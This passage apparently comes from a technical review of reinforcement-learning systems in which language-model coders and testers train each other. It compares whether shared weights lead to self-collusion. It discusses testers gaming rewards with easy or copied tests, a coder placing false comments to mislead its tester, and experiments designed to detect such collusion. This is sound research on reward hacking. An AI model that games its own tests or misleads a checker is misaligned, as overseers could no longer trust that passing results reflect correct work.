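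| Coder | Tester | 1 round | 8 rounds | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 28.4 | 31.8 | 1.7% |
| Untrained | ReVeal | 29.0 | 33.8 | 0.9% |
| ReVeal | Untrained | 34.6 | 36.8 | 1.3% |
| ReVeal | ReVeal | 34.8 | 37.7 | 0.0% |

After eight rounds, replacing the untrained tester with ReVeal added 2.0 points for the untrained coder and 0.9 for ReVeal's own coder. The two mixed pairs have separate weights, but one member of each is untrained, so they measure the value of training each role, not the effect of sharing weights. As with CURE, the missing control is two copies of the starting model, one trained only to write code and the other only to write tests. ReVeal already calculates a separate reward total for each turn, so the same rewards would work for training the two copies.

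Jin and colleagues compare ReVeal with CTRL, an earlier system in which a separately trained critic advises a coder. CTRL solved 33.4% of LiveCodeBench problems, and they take ReVeal's higher score as support for training both roles together. But CTRL used a different coder, its critic didn't run tests, and it was scored on an older set of problems. On a set closer to CTRL's, a ReVeal model trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 38.0%, while the same starting model trained only to write code, without a tester, scored 33.9%.

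## UTRL: two models trained against each other in turn

UTRL, which Lee and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, trains two models with opposing rewards. The tester is rewarded for exposing faults in the coder's programs, and the coder is rewarded for passing the tests. Unlike CURE and ReVeal, UTRL scores the coder on the tester's own tests, so it is better suited to showing any benefit from separate weights.

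Both models start as copies of Qwen3-4B, share no weights once training begins, and take only the task description as input. For each task, the tester writes 12 tests and reasons about each one before giving its input and expected output. UTRL trains on 15,249 competition problems from TACO, each with a reference solution, and needs no human-written tests.

### The two rewards

UTRL first runs the tester's tests on the reference solution and discards any that it fails. It then runs eight of the coder's programs on the remaining tests and counts a program as caught if it fails at least one. (The published formula instead counts programs that pass at least one test, but the accompanying text and worked example give the rule used here.) If the tester writes *n* tests and *v* of them are correct, its reward is

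$$R_{\text{tester}} = 0.85 \times \frac{\text{programs caught}}{8} + 0.15 \times \frac{v}{\max(n,\,12)}$$

The coder's reward for a program is the share of the correct tests that it passes:

$$R_{\text{coder}} = \frac{\text{correct tests passed}}{v}$$

Here is how the tester's reward works out for three possible sets of tests.

| Set of tests | Correct tests | Programs caught | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
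| 12 hard tests | 9 | 5 of 8 | 0.64 |
| 12 easy tests | 12 | 2 of 8 | 0.36 |
| 3 examples copied from the task | 3 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |

The minimum of 12 in the formula lowers the score of the copied examples, which would otherwise tie with the 12 easy tests. When Lee and colleagues removed the minimum, the tester ended up just copying two or three examples from the task description. ReVeal's test reward has no such minimum, so this result strengthens the suspicion that many of ReVeal's tests are copies.

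### Who trains when

Lee and colleagues trained one model at a time and kept the other fixed. They first trained the tester for 50 steps, then the coder for 330 steps on tests from that tester, and then the tester for another 170 steps against the improved coder. A third round brought no notable gain, though they expect that a larger tester could improve for longer.

After its first turn of training, the tester caught 63% of the original coder's programs. That fell to 38% when the trained coder replaced the original, then rose to 45% after the tester's second turn. Lee and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the new programs are harder to tell from correct ones. Some of the new programs are correct, so no valid test can catch them, but the coder's accuracy rose only from about 8% to 15%. By a rough calculation, about 30% of the original coder's programs were wrong but passed the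 tests, compared with nearly half of the trained coder's. Many of these programs may be closer to correct than before and fail only on rare inputs. Even so, the coder improved faster at passing this tester's tests than at solving the problems.

Training the models in turn also gives some protection against self-collusion, because nothing the coder learns during its turn can change the tests. A single model could have the same protection if a frozen copy wrote the tests while the model trained on coding. Some of the apparent benefit of separate weights may therefore come from alternating the training.

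### Better tests than GPT-4.1 and supervised training

Lee and colleagues evaluated the generated tests in two ways on 945 TACO problems. First, they had Qwen3-8B write 32 programs per problem and used the tests to choose which one to submit. Second, they compared how the generated tests and the dataset's tests rank 128 programs. They call this measure fidelity, and a score of 1 means the two rankings are the same.

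| Tests written by | Problems solved (%) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| No tests, one attempt | 8.0 | |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised on dataset tests | 11.7 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-4B, UTRL | 14.9 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, UTRL | 15.0 | 0.83 |
| Dataset tests | 20.3 | |

UTRL's 4B tester picked better programs than GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and nearly matched it on fidelity. The tester achieved a little over half the improvement that the dataset's own tests make possible.

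The supervised model learned to write tests without reasoning first, which put it at a disadvantage. A version trained on reasoning and tests from Gemini 2.5 Flash had higher fidelity, at 0.65, but picked worse programs than the version trained on dataset tests. Lee and colleagues also sampled eight sets of tests per problem, kept the one with the highest discrimination reward, and trained the model to imitate it. That tester reached only 9.9%, so the reward helped far more in reinforcement learning than in choosing examples for the model to imitate.

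UTRL also beat CURE when both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the same 4,500 or so problems. UTRL's tests led to 14.1% of problems being solved, compared with 9.7% for CURE's. CURE trains one model for both roles, but the gap may not be due to UTRL's separate weights, because the systems differ in two other ways that could each explain it. UTRL rewards a whole set of tests, so a second test that catches the same bugs adds almost nothing to the reward, while CURE scores each test alone. The two systems also use different ground truth.

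### How much the opponent adds

Most of the tester's improvement didn't depend on the coder. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the tester for 50 steps with only the reward for correct tests, which ignores the coder's programs. The share of problems Qwen3-8B solved rose from 9.8% to 13.1%. Adding the reward for catching the coder's programs raised it to 13.8%, and the second turn, against the trained coder, raised it to 14.9%.

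Even that last gain may not come entirely from the stronger opponent, because the second turn also used five times the first turn's learning rate. The 14B tester in the table had only one turn, so it never faced a trained coder. A tester rewarded only for catching programs, with no separate reward for correct tests, scored 11.5%, and about half of its tests were wrong.

### A coder trained on generated tests

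The coder solved 15.3% of the 945 TACO problems at the first attempt, compared with 15.9% for the same model trained on the dataset's tests, a difference of about six problems. Training on tests from GPT-4o gave less than 12%, and supervised training on the reference solutions gave 3.6%.

On their project page, Lee and colleagues say the tester's tests beat GPT-4o's because they adapt to the coder. But the tester stayed fixed throughout the coder's 330 steps. A simpler explanation is that the tester was already better than GPT-4o after its first turn of training, when Qwen3-8B solved 13.8% of problems with the tester's tests and 10.9% with GPT-4o's.

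This is good evidence that generated tests can replace human-written ones in training a coding model, provided that a reference solution is used to filter out incorrect tests. It is unclear how much of the result depends on that filter.

### Programs by unfamiliar coders

A tester trained against one coder might learn to catch only that coder's mistakes. If so, its advantage over GPT-4.1 should be larger on programs by Qwen3-4B, the model the coder started from, than on programs by other models. The table shows the percentage of TACO problems solved when each set of tests is used to pick one of 32 programs.

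| Programs written by | GPT-4.1's tests | UTRL, first turn | UTRL, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.9 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 13.8 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.1 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

The advantage doesn't shrink much. After the second turn, it is 1.3 points on Qwen3-4B's programs, 1.1 on GPT-4o's, and larger in between. The second turn helped least on Qwen3-4B's own programs. On LiveCodeBench, using the tester's tests with Qwen3-8B's programs solved 59.3% of problems, compared with 58.3% for GPT-4.1's tests and 55.4% for the untrained model's.

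These results suggest that the tester learned to find faults in code generally, not just in its opponent's. This fits its training, since it never saw its opponent's code and improved mostly by learning to write correct tests, which help with any coder. The evidence is limited, because three of the four coders belong to the Qwen3 family and a one-point difference amounts to fewer than ten problems.

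### ATGen: an opponent that never trains

*ATGen* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025), also at ICLR 2026, uses a white-box tester and an opponent from another developer. The tester starts from Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and the opponent, GPT-4o-mini, writes the buggy programs. The two models share no weights, and *ATGen* trains only the tester.

GPT-4o-mini doesn't learn to hide its bugs, although the paper describes an opponent that keeps producing harder ones. When the tester catches a bug, ATGen samples more of GPT-4o-mini's ordinary attempts at the task and looks for one that passes the tester's current test but fails the dataset's tests. That program becomes the next target. These harder programs made up 17% of the training programs with up to 10 attempts and 24% with up to 30.

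The harder bugs helped a little. Before training, 14.4% of the 7B tester's tests were correct and exposed the bug they targeted. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of bugs raised this to 34.0%, and adding harder bugs raised it to 37.0%. Another run with what appears to be the same setup reached 36.2%, so part of the three-point gain could be noise. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to plant subtle bugs on purpose, the tester reached only 32.7%, less than with the fixed set. They suggest that planted bugs are unlike the mistakes models naturally make.

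These figures don't measure transfer, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the buggy programs used for evaluation. Another experiment gives some evidence of transfer. In it, the tester's tests were used to reward a Qwen2.5-3B coder during training, and that coder did better than coders trained on tests from the untrained 7B model or from UTGen, an earlier tester built by supervised training.

### Test Cases Scaling: a shared tester that also transfers

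Test Cases Scaling (TCS), from Xu and colleagues, uses one model with a single set of weights to write both code and tests. As the tester, the model reads a program it wrote a few steps earlier. In the first stage of training, a test earns a reward of 1 if the reference solution passes it and it isn't copied from the task description. Once about 75% of tests succeed, the second stage begins, and a test must also make a particular wrong program fail. Starting with the second stage left the tester with almost no rewards to learn from.

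The trained 7B model could also test programs by other models. On LiveCodeBench, several strong closed models wrote eight programs per problem, and TCS's tests picked better programs than the models' own tests did. This is a demanding test of transfer because a white-box tester has to read unfamiliar code and look for ways to make it fail. The result shows that a tester doesn't need separate weights to learn skills that work on other models' programs.

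Xu and colleagues also trained a 1.5B model on each role alone. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, and the percentage solved when the model's own tests are used to select among several programs (16 on TACO, 32 on LiveCodeBench).

| Trained to write | TACO, first attempt | TACO, own tests | LiveCodeBench, first attempt | LiveCodeBench, own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
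| Neither | 5.6 | 5.8 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Code | 11.2 | 11.9 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| Tests | 7.9 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Both | 12.3 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 27.5 |

These runs give firmer evidence that learning to write tests helps a model write code. The model trained only to write tests also got better at writing code. The model trained on both tasks scored one or two points higher than the code-only model on the first attempt, even though both trained for 450 steps and it spent some of those steps on tests. A code model that doesn't share weights with the test model would not get this benefit.

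The case for a shared tester is weaker. When the tests-only model chose among the shared model's programs, the score fell from 20.5% to 18.8% on TACO and from 27.5% to 25.9% on LiveCodeBench. But the tests-only model was presumably trained on its own programs, which came from a weaker coder. Xu and colleagues suggest that a stronger coder gives the tester harder bugs to learn from. A separate tester could be trained on a stronger coder's bugs too.

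### The runs that would settle it

Xu and colleagues, like CURE's developers, report no run that pairs the code-only model with a separate tester trained on that model's programs.

UTRL doesn't include a control in which one copy of Qwen3-4B takes both turns with the same rewards and number of steps. It therefore shows that two models can train each other successfully, but not that they need separate weights. ATGen can't show whether separate weights are needed either, because it never trains its coder. Code-A1, which also rewards the tester when the coder fails, does include a comparison with a single model.

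## Code-A1: one model compared with two

Wang and colleagues (a different team from CURE's) trained Code-A1's coder and tester with separate weights, then trained a single model in both roles on the same problems. The pair's code scored higher at all three model sizes, by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. The researchers attribute the gain to tests aimed at the particular program, which they think only a separate tester can safely write. But the single model, unlike the separate tester, never saw the code when it wrote tests, so the two setups differed in what the tester read as well as in whether the roles shared weights.

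### How the pair trains

Both models start from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters, and train on 9,688 hard problems from KodCode, a dataset of Python tasks. The coder writes eight programs per problem. The tester reads the problem and one of the programs, and writes several sets of eight tests meant to make that program fail. The tester's prompt describes every program as buggy, even the correct ones.

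A script then runs each test's input through a reference solution. If the tester's expected output is wrong, the script corrects it and keeps the test, whereas UTRL would discard it. The tester still loses credit for the mistake. The script drops repeated tests and tests whose input crashes the reference solution, and the tester loses credit for those too.

The coder's reward is the share of tests that its program passes. The tester's reward for a set of tests is

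$$R_{\text{tester}} = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)D$$

where *V* is the share of the tests that were valid as written, and *D* is a difficulty score that rises as the program fails more of them. In the main runs α is 0.5. GRPO compares sets of tests written for the same program, and the tester learns only from the programs whose sets differ most in reward.

Code-A1 also keeps a store of failed tests, called the Mistake Book. A test enters the book with a count of 1 when a program fails it. Later failures add 1 to the count, passes subtract 1, and the test leaves the book when the count reaches zero. When a problem comes up again, the coder's programs are run on the problem's stored tests as well as the new ones. The first pass through the data takes 38 steps, so the book has no effect before then. The book is meant to stop the coder from forgetting old fixes. It should also limit the damage from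 easy tests, because a batch of easy new tests doesn't remove the hard old ones.

### Learning to find the repeated triple

The triple-sum program discussed earlier, which sometimes returns the same triple twice, comes from Code-A1's coder. After a match, the program moves both of its pointers inward, so it repeats a triple only if another pair with the same values lies between the two numbers it just matched. In `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]`, with a target of 0, it fixes −2, matches the outer pair of 1s, and then matches the inner pair. Four zeros don't expose the bug because the program fixes one zero and matches the outer two of the remaining three, which leaves only one between them.

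Before training, the tester wrote eight correct tests for this problem, including the four zeros, and the program passed them all. After training, the tester again wrote eight correct tests, and six of them exposed the bug. The two that missed it were the four zeros again and `[-100, 50, 50, 50]`, which needs one more 50 to make a second pair.

The table gives the reward for each set at three values of α, with stored tests ignored and *D* taken to be the share of tests the program fails.

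| Set of tests | Valid | Failed by the program | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After training | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |

If α is 1, the reward does not favor the second set, and in a run with that setting the 1.5B tester ended up writing trivial tests. If α is 0, the tester gets no reward for predicting outputs correctly. Training became unstable with that setting, and the tester's combined score (the share of correct tests multiplied by the mutation score) was 3.94 out of 100, compared with 7.14 when α was 0.5.

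The example shows that a tester can learn to target a bug when its reward includes difficulty. It provides little evidence about the effect of separate weights, because there is no matching set of tests from the single model.

### The scores for one model and for two

The next table gives average scores on three Python benchmarks: HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. It includes a coder trained on the tests that come with the KodCode dataset. Wang and colleagues describe those tests as human annotations, but KodCode's developers call the dataset synthetic, so a model may have written many of the tests.

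| Size | Before training | Dataset's tests | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

The single model gets most of the benefit of training. At 1.5B, it gains 4.67 points over the starting model and the pair gains 5.74. At 7B, the gains are 2.04 and 2.37. Code-A1 reports one figure per setting and doesn't estimate how much results vary between training runs, so the pair's 0.33-point lead at 7B could easily be noise. The pair's leads at the smaller sizes are more convincing, although at 1.5B the single model did slightly better on MBPP+.

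The results for tests are more surprising. Accuracy is the share of tests that are correct, and the mutation score is the share of planted bugs that the tests catch. Both are measured with five samples.

| Size | Accuracy, one model | Accuracy, two models | Mutation score, one model | Mutation score, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 23.39 | 27.05 | 28.91 | 26.41 |
| 3B | 29.64 | 30.86 | 50.92 | 49.56 |
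| 7B | 35.13 | 37.15 | 55.57 | 53.14 |

The separate tester wrote correct tests more often, but the single model had the higher mutation score at all three sizes. If shared weights led to easy tests, or if tests written without the code were too generic, the single model should have caught fewer bugs. The pair still had the higher combined score, by 0.38, 0.20 and 0.22 points from the smallest size to the largest, but only because its tests were correct more often.

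Two things limit what we can conclude from the mutation scores. Planted bugs may differ from the coder's mistakes, which Code-A1 trains its tester on. The ranking also depends on the number of samples. With one sample instead of five, the separate tester has the higher mutation score at 1.5B and 7B but the lower one at 3B.

Another experiment used the 3B tester to choose among 16 programs. Replacing the untrained tester with Code-A1's raised the average from 65.13 to 65.82 with the untrained coder, and from 67.45 to 67.81 with Code-A1's coder. These gains are small, and the experiment didn't include the single model's tests.

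### What else differed between the runs

The pair has twice as many weights as the single model. Only the pair's coder takes the coding benchmarks, so the coder and the single model write code with the same number of parameters. The coder can devote all of its parameters to coding, which is arguably the whole point of separating the roles. But a developer with enough memory to train two 1.5B models could train one 3B model instead, and the shared 3B model scored 64.67, against 56.95 for the 1.5B pair. Even before this training, the 3B model scored 60.84. The 3B model takes more compute to run, since the pair needs only its 1.5B coder to write code. For a fixed amount of training memory, though, one larger model looks much better than two small ones.

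It's unclear whether supervised training gave the separate tester a head start. The paper's appendix presents supervised training, on wrong programs paired with the dataset's tests, as a baseline for reinforcement learning. The paper's outline of Code-A1's training has no supervised stage, and the default settings released for the 1.5B pair start both models from the plain Qwen checkpoint. Any head start was probably small, because supervised training on its own raised the combined score from 3.63 to 4.35 at 1.5B and slightly lowered it at the two larger sizes.

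The two setups also sample tests differently. The single model writes eight sets of tests for a problem, and all eight programs are run on every set. The pair's tester writes several sets for each program, and each program is run on tests written for it, so the tester produces many more tests per problem.

The single model probably had a Mistake Book too, because the later steps of that run are described as following Code-A1's design. If it didn't, the Mistake Book alone could explain the pair's lead at 1.5B, because without it the pair's score fell to 55.78, just below the single model's 55.88.

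### Hiding the code from the separate tester

The most informative experiment, run only on the 1.5B models, removes the candidate program from the separate tester's prompt. The coder and tester can share weights or have separate ones, and the tester can see the code or not. Together with the main results, this experiment covers three of these four combinations, but all four are needed to distinguish the effect of separate weights from the effect of seeing the code.

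| Average code score, 1.5B | Tester sees the code | Tester doesn't see the code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 56.95 | 55.00 |
| Shared weights | not run | 55.88 |

When neither tester sees the code, the single model scores 0.88 points higher than the pair and has a higher combined test score, 6.76 against 5.59. The pair scores higher only when its tester sees the code, which suggests that seeing the code, rather than having separate weights, produced the gain. If the single model gained as much from seeing the code as the pair did, it would score about 57.8 and beat Code-A1. The paper has no run in which a single model sees the code, so we don't know whether it would.

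However, the 1.95-point drop may exaggerate the value of seeing the code. If the hidden-code run kept Code-A1's way of sampling, each program still faced its own sets of tests, even though the tester could no longer see the program. Two equally flawed programs could then earn different rewards because one got easier tests by chance. GRPO compares programs with one another, so this would add noise to the coder's training. The single model avoids the problem by running all its programs on the same tests.

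Another experiment also suggests that something was wrong with the hidden-code run. Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5B coder on fixed sets of tests that different testers had written in advance, with these results.

| Source of the fixed tests | Average code score |
|---|---|
| Untrained tester | 55.40 |
| Tester after supervised training only | 56.22 |
| Dataset | 56.23 |
| Code-A1's trained tester | 56.75 |

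The coder trained on fixed tests from the untrained tester did better than the coder from the hidden-code run, even though the tester in that run was learning throughout. Either the way that run sampled tests made its coder worse, or results vary by half a point or more between runs. If they vary that much, the pair's 1.07-point lead over the single model is also less certain.

In the last row, fixed tests from the trained tester came within 0.20 points of the full system, so most of the benefit seems to come from better tests. A live opponent that reads each new program adds little at this size.

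Removing the tester's predicted outputs made little difference to the coder, whose average fell from 56.95 to 56.59, because the reference solution supplies the right outputs. But the tester's accuracy at writing complete tests fell from 27.05% to 11.18%.

### Would a single model collude with itself?

Code-A1 hides the code from the single model to prevent self-collusion, which it predicts but doesn't demonstrate. Whether self-collusion would happen depends on which reward is applied to each part of the model's output.

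Suppose one set of weights writes a program *c* and a test *t*, and the program earns a reward $R_C$ for passing. Changing either the program or the test could raise that reward. The full gradient, which is the direction of change that raises the expected reward fastest, therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla J_C = \mathbb{E}\left[R_C\,\nabla\log\pi(c) + R_C\,\nabla\log\pi(t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to an output. The first part raises the probability of programs that pass. The second raises the probability of tests that are easy to pass, which is the incentive to collude.

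GRPO with a separate reward for each role leaves the second part out. It uses the coder's advantage $A_C$ for the program and the tester's advantage $A_T$ for the test:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[A_C\,\nabla\log\pi(c) + A_T\,\nabla\log\pi(t)\right]$$

An easy test still brings the coder a high reward, but that reward doesn't reinforce the writing of the test.

For example, a buggy program might pass every test in an easy set and half the tests in a hard set, where both sets contain only valid tests. The table shows each set's score under three rules.

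| Rule for scoring the tests | Easy set | Hard set | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's reward only, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | the hard set |
| Both roles' rewards added, α = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | the easy set |
| Both roles' rewards added, α = 0 | 1 | 1 | neither |

When α is 0, the two rewards are exact opposites, so adding them leaves nothing to learn from. In Code-A1's setting, the difficulty score counts for only half as much as the coder's pass rate, so the sum rewards easy tests. Two models with separate weights would also learn to write easy tests if both were trained on that sum, so the problem comes from adding the rewards rather than from sharing weights.

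Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, prove a related result for zero-sum games. In the case they analyse, the model writes one answer containing both players' strategies, and GRPO scores that answer as *r* for one player and −*r* for the other within the same group. The group's average is then zero, the two advantages cancel, and the game has no effect on the update. They point out that this result doesn't apply to separate copies of a policy. It also wouldn't apply to a coder and tester that share weights but have separate groups, because the program and the test are different outputs.

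### Shared weights with opposing rewards

Other experiments show that a single model can learn from opposing rewards. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. It scored each player's turns only by that player's result, compared with a running average for the same role in the same game. Qwen3-4B-Base learned the games, and its average score across eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Without the separate averages, the model began leaving its reasoning blank after about 200 training steps. Sharing weights between opponents can therefore make training fragile, though this failure wasn't collusion.

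Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) provide a closer parallel in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. They trained one model both to plant bugs in correct programs and to repair them, with separate GRPO groups for the two roles. The model sees the correct code when it plants a bug, and its reward is highest when some repair attempts succeed and others fail. A frozen copy of the repairer fixed fewer of the bugs as training went on, whereas collusion between the two roles would have made them easier to repair.

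The bugs did become less like the ones found in real code, and repair of human-written bugs got worse later in training. Choi and colleagues countered this by rewarding bugs that resembled a set of realistic examples and adding those examples to the repair training. The average repair rate rose from 29.1% to 36.1%. They report that the gains hold whether or not the two roles share weights.

This is good evidence that shared weights don't by themselves lead a model to make its own tasks easy, even when it can see the code. But it doesn't directly test Code-A1's claim, because planting bugs is a different role from writing tests, and trusted tests judge every repair.

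Code-A1's own single model shows little sign of collusion either. Its mutation scores were higher than the separate tester's, and its code scores came within half a point of those from training on the dataset's tests. Hiding the code wouldn't have stopped the model from writing easy tests, because it could test a program on an empty list without reading it. Hiding the code does prevent a subtler form of collusion, in which the tester picks inputs that look difficult but that this particular program happens to handle.

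### Other ways to end up with easy tests

A tester can write easy tests simply because its reward favours them, as Code-A1's separate tester did when α was 1.

The model may also fail to produce anything harder. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, a single model plants bugs and repairs them, and it loses reward for planting bugs that it always repairs. With a plain prompt, it still planted superficial one-line bugs. Asking it to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes gave better training material. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs the model produces, so a reward for difficulty helps little if those outputs are all easy.

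Collusion in the stricter sense could arise if a model writes a program and its tests in one attempt and gets a single reward for the whole attempt. The reward for passing would then reinforce easy tests as well as the program. ReVeal comes close to this arrangement, but Jin and colleagues base the shared reward on the dataset's tests, so the model's own easy tests can't inflate it.

The coder could also mislead a tester that reads its code. For example, a false comment saying that the program already removes duplicates might lead the tester to check for other bugs instead. If the program then passed more tests, training would reinforce writing such comments. This could happen with separate weights too, although the tester's reward for finding bugs would counteract it. A shared policy might be more vulnerable, because the tester may be especially likely to accept the coder's reasoning.

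Finally, when one model writes both the code and the tests, training it to code may accidentally change how it writes tests. These changes needn't make the tests easier, but developers could unintentionally select for easy tests if they kept the checkpoint with the highest coder reward and that reward came from the model's own tests. Judging checkpoints on trusted tests would avoid this.

The missing experiment would give a shared policy the candidate code, keep the two roles' rewards and GRPO groups separate, and leave the rest of Code-A1 unchanged. The share of wrong programs that pass every generated test would show whether the tests were getting easier. A second run with the rewards added together would show whether this measure can detect collusion when there is an incentive for it.

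*ACE* (2026) is another system in which one model alternates between solving problems and writing tests to break the solutions. It doesn't fill the gap, because its tester works from the problem description and writes test inputs without expected outputs.

### The comparison with CURE

Wang and colleagues also compare Code-A1 with the released CURE models and treat the result as further support for separate weights. Including their own single model in the comparison changes how that result should be interpreted.

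| Model | Weights | Code average | Combined test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, 7B | shared | 64.33 | 10.95 |
| Code-A1's single model, 3B | shared | 64.67 | 15.09 |
| Code-A1, 3B | separate | 66.15 | 15.29 |
| CURE, 14B | shared | 68.05 | 17.14 |
| Code-A1's single model, 7B | shared | 70.39 | 19.52 |
| Code-A1, 7B | separate | 70.72 | 19.74 |

Code-A1 beats CURE models about twice its size, but so does the single model. Separate weights therefore can't be the main reason. The starting model is a more likely reason, since Code-A1 begins with a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for code, while CURE's 7B and 14B models begin with the general version. Before this training, the 7B code model already scored 68.35, slightly more than CURE's 14B model did after training. The Code-A1 paper acknowledges that the different starting models confound the comparison.

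CURE's 4B model, which reasons at length before answering, has a combined test score of 21.30, higher than any Code-A1 tester, including the 7B one. It scores higher even though it uses the same weights to write code and tests, and learned to write tests without seeing the code. Its code average is 58.29, well below that of the 3B pair. For writing tests, reasoning at length may matter more than whether the tester has its own weights.

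Code-A1 reports experiments only on individual Python functions, with tests that compare a function's output to an expected value. It leaves open whether the method would work for longer programs, other languages, or tests that involve files or a sequence of actions. It also suggests that agreement among several programs might replace the reference solutions, though that would bring back the problem of shared mistakes.

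## Stronger-MAS: the same coder and tester with shared and separate weights

Of these systems, Stronger-MAS comes closest to testing the effect of sharing weights alone. Zhao and colleagues trained the same coder and tester twice, once with shared weights and once with separate weights, using the same starting model, prompts and rewards. The tester gets the same kind of information in both versions, so the comparison is much cleaner than in Code-A1, where the separate tester could read the code but the single model couldn't.

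Separate policies did better than a shared one in five of six coding comparisons and tied in the sixth. The largest gap was 3.1 percentage points, which is larger than any in Code-A1. The paper, which ICLR 2026 lists as *Stronger Together*, also covers mathematics, games and path planning, where separate policies didn't always do better.

### Up to four turns of revision

In the first turn, both roles read the task, then the coder writes a program and the tester writes one test. If the program's output matches the test's expected output, the attempt ends. Otherwise both roles see a record of the mismatch and revise their own work, for at most four turns. Each role is prompted to work out first whether the test is correct. If it is, the coder should fix the program. Otherwise, the coder should keep the program and the tester should correct the test.

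The program in the earlier example sometimes returns the same triple twice. A correct test with repeated 1s exposes the bug and gives the coder a chance to fix it. If the tester chooses an empty list instead, the program passes and the attempt ends with the bug still there. The same happens if the tester makes the same mistake as the coder and includes the repeated triple in the expected output.

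Stronger-MAS does not make clear how much of the program the tester receives when it revises its test. According to the main text, later prompts contain the earlier code, but the appendix lists only the test and the program's output in the tester's record.

Extra turns alone don't explain the results. Zhao and colleagues also let a single 8B model revise its own answers with no tester, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 22.8% to 7.8%. After reinforcement learning, revising still lowered the score, from 25.7% to 16.8%. These runs apparently had no feedback from running the code, so they don't show whether the benefit comes from adding a tester role or only from seeing test results.

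### Comparing outputs from the same turn

GRPO compares outputs that a model wrote for the same prompt. Attempts at a task share a prompt in the first turn, but every later prompt contains the results of earlier turns. If the model made four complete attempts, its second-turn prompts would usually all differ, and GRPO would have nothing to compare each output with.

The paper's training method, AT-GRPO (agent- and turn-wise GRPO), solves this by branching at every turn. Each role writes four outputs for the same prompt. These four form a group, so a program is never compared with a test, even when one model writes both. The output with the highest reward continues to the next turn, while the others are used only for training.

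Branching creates a difference between training and ordinary use. In training, each revision starts from the best of four drafts, chosen using trusted tests and reference solutions. In ordinary use there is only one draft and no trusted reference, so the model has to revise worse drafts than those it trained on. This affects the versions with shared and separate weights equally.

### The rewards for code and tests

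Each role's reward is a team score plus a score for its own work. The team score, *p*, is the share of the dataset's tests that the program passes. The coder's own score is 0.8*p*, plus 0.1 if the program has no syntax errors and 0.1 if it runs without crashing on a few of the tests. The coder therefore earns 1.8*p* + 0.2 in total for a program that meets both conditions. According to the main text, the tester's own score is 1 if a reference solution passes its test and 0 if it fails.

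The team score is meant to make the roles cooperate, but as the algorithm is written, it has no effect on how the tester learns. The four tests in a group are all paired with the same program, so they all get the same team score, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

Suppose the program that repeats triples passes 60% of the dataset's tests, and the tester writes the four tests from the first example.

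| Test | Exposes the bug | Team score | Tester's own score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed list | no | 0.6 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Repeated 1s | yes | 0.6 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Empty list | no | 0.6 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Repeated 1s, wrong answer | no | 0.6 | 0 | −1.73 |

The advantages would be the same whether the team score was 0 or 1. Training discourages the wrong test, but it encourages the empty list as strongly as the test that exposes the bug. ReVeal handles this better because it gives the tester credit when the next program improves.

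The tie also undermines a proof in the paper's appendix that continuing with the highest-reward output is the best choice. The proof assumes that outputs with equal rewards are equally likely to lead to success. The empty list and the repeated 1s have equal rewards, but only the repeated 1s can lead to a fix.

A different appendix describes a tester reward that does give credit for catching bugs, with full credit for a mutation score of 0.6 or more. Zhao and colleagues can't have used it exactly as written, because its weights add up to 1.8 and the accompanying formula requires a total of 1. The main text twice describes the reward as depending only on the reference solution, so the experiments probably used that version.

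Either way, self-collusion can't explain why separate policies did better, because the dataset's tests score the coder in both versions.

### One pooled update or two separate updates

Let $D_C$ be the coder's programs with their advantages, and $D_T$ the tester's tests with theirs. The shared policy has one set of weights θ, which it updates on both:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta;\, D_C \cup D_T)$$

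Separate policies have weights $\theta_C$ and $\theta_T$, and each learns only from its own role's outputs:

$$\theta_C \leftarrow \theta_C - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_C;\, D_C) \qquad\qquad \theta_T \leftarrow \theta_T - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_T;\, D_T)$$

Here *L* is the training loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. In a turn with four programs and four tests, the shared policy learns from all eight outputs, while each separate policy learns from four.

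When the coder and tester share a policy, an update that makes a test more likely also changes how the model writes programs, which can improve or worsen them. If their policies are separate, the tester can influence the coder only through the mismatches that appear in the coder's prompt.

### The coding results

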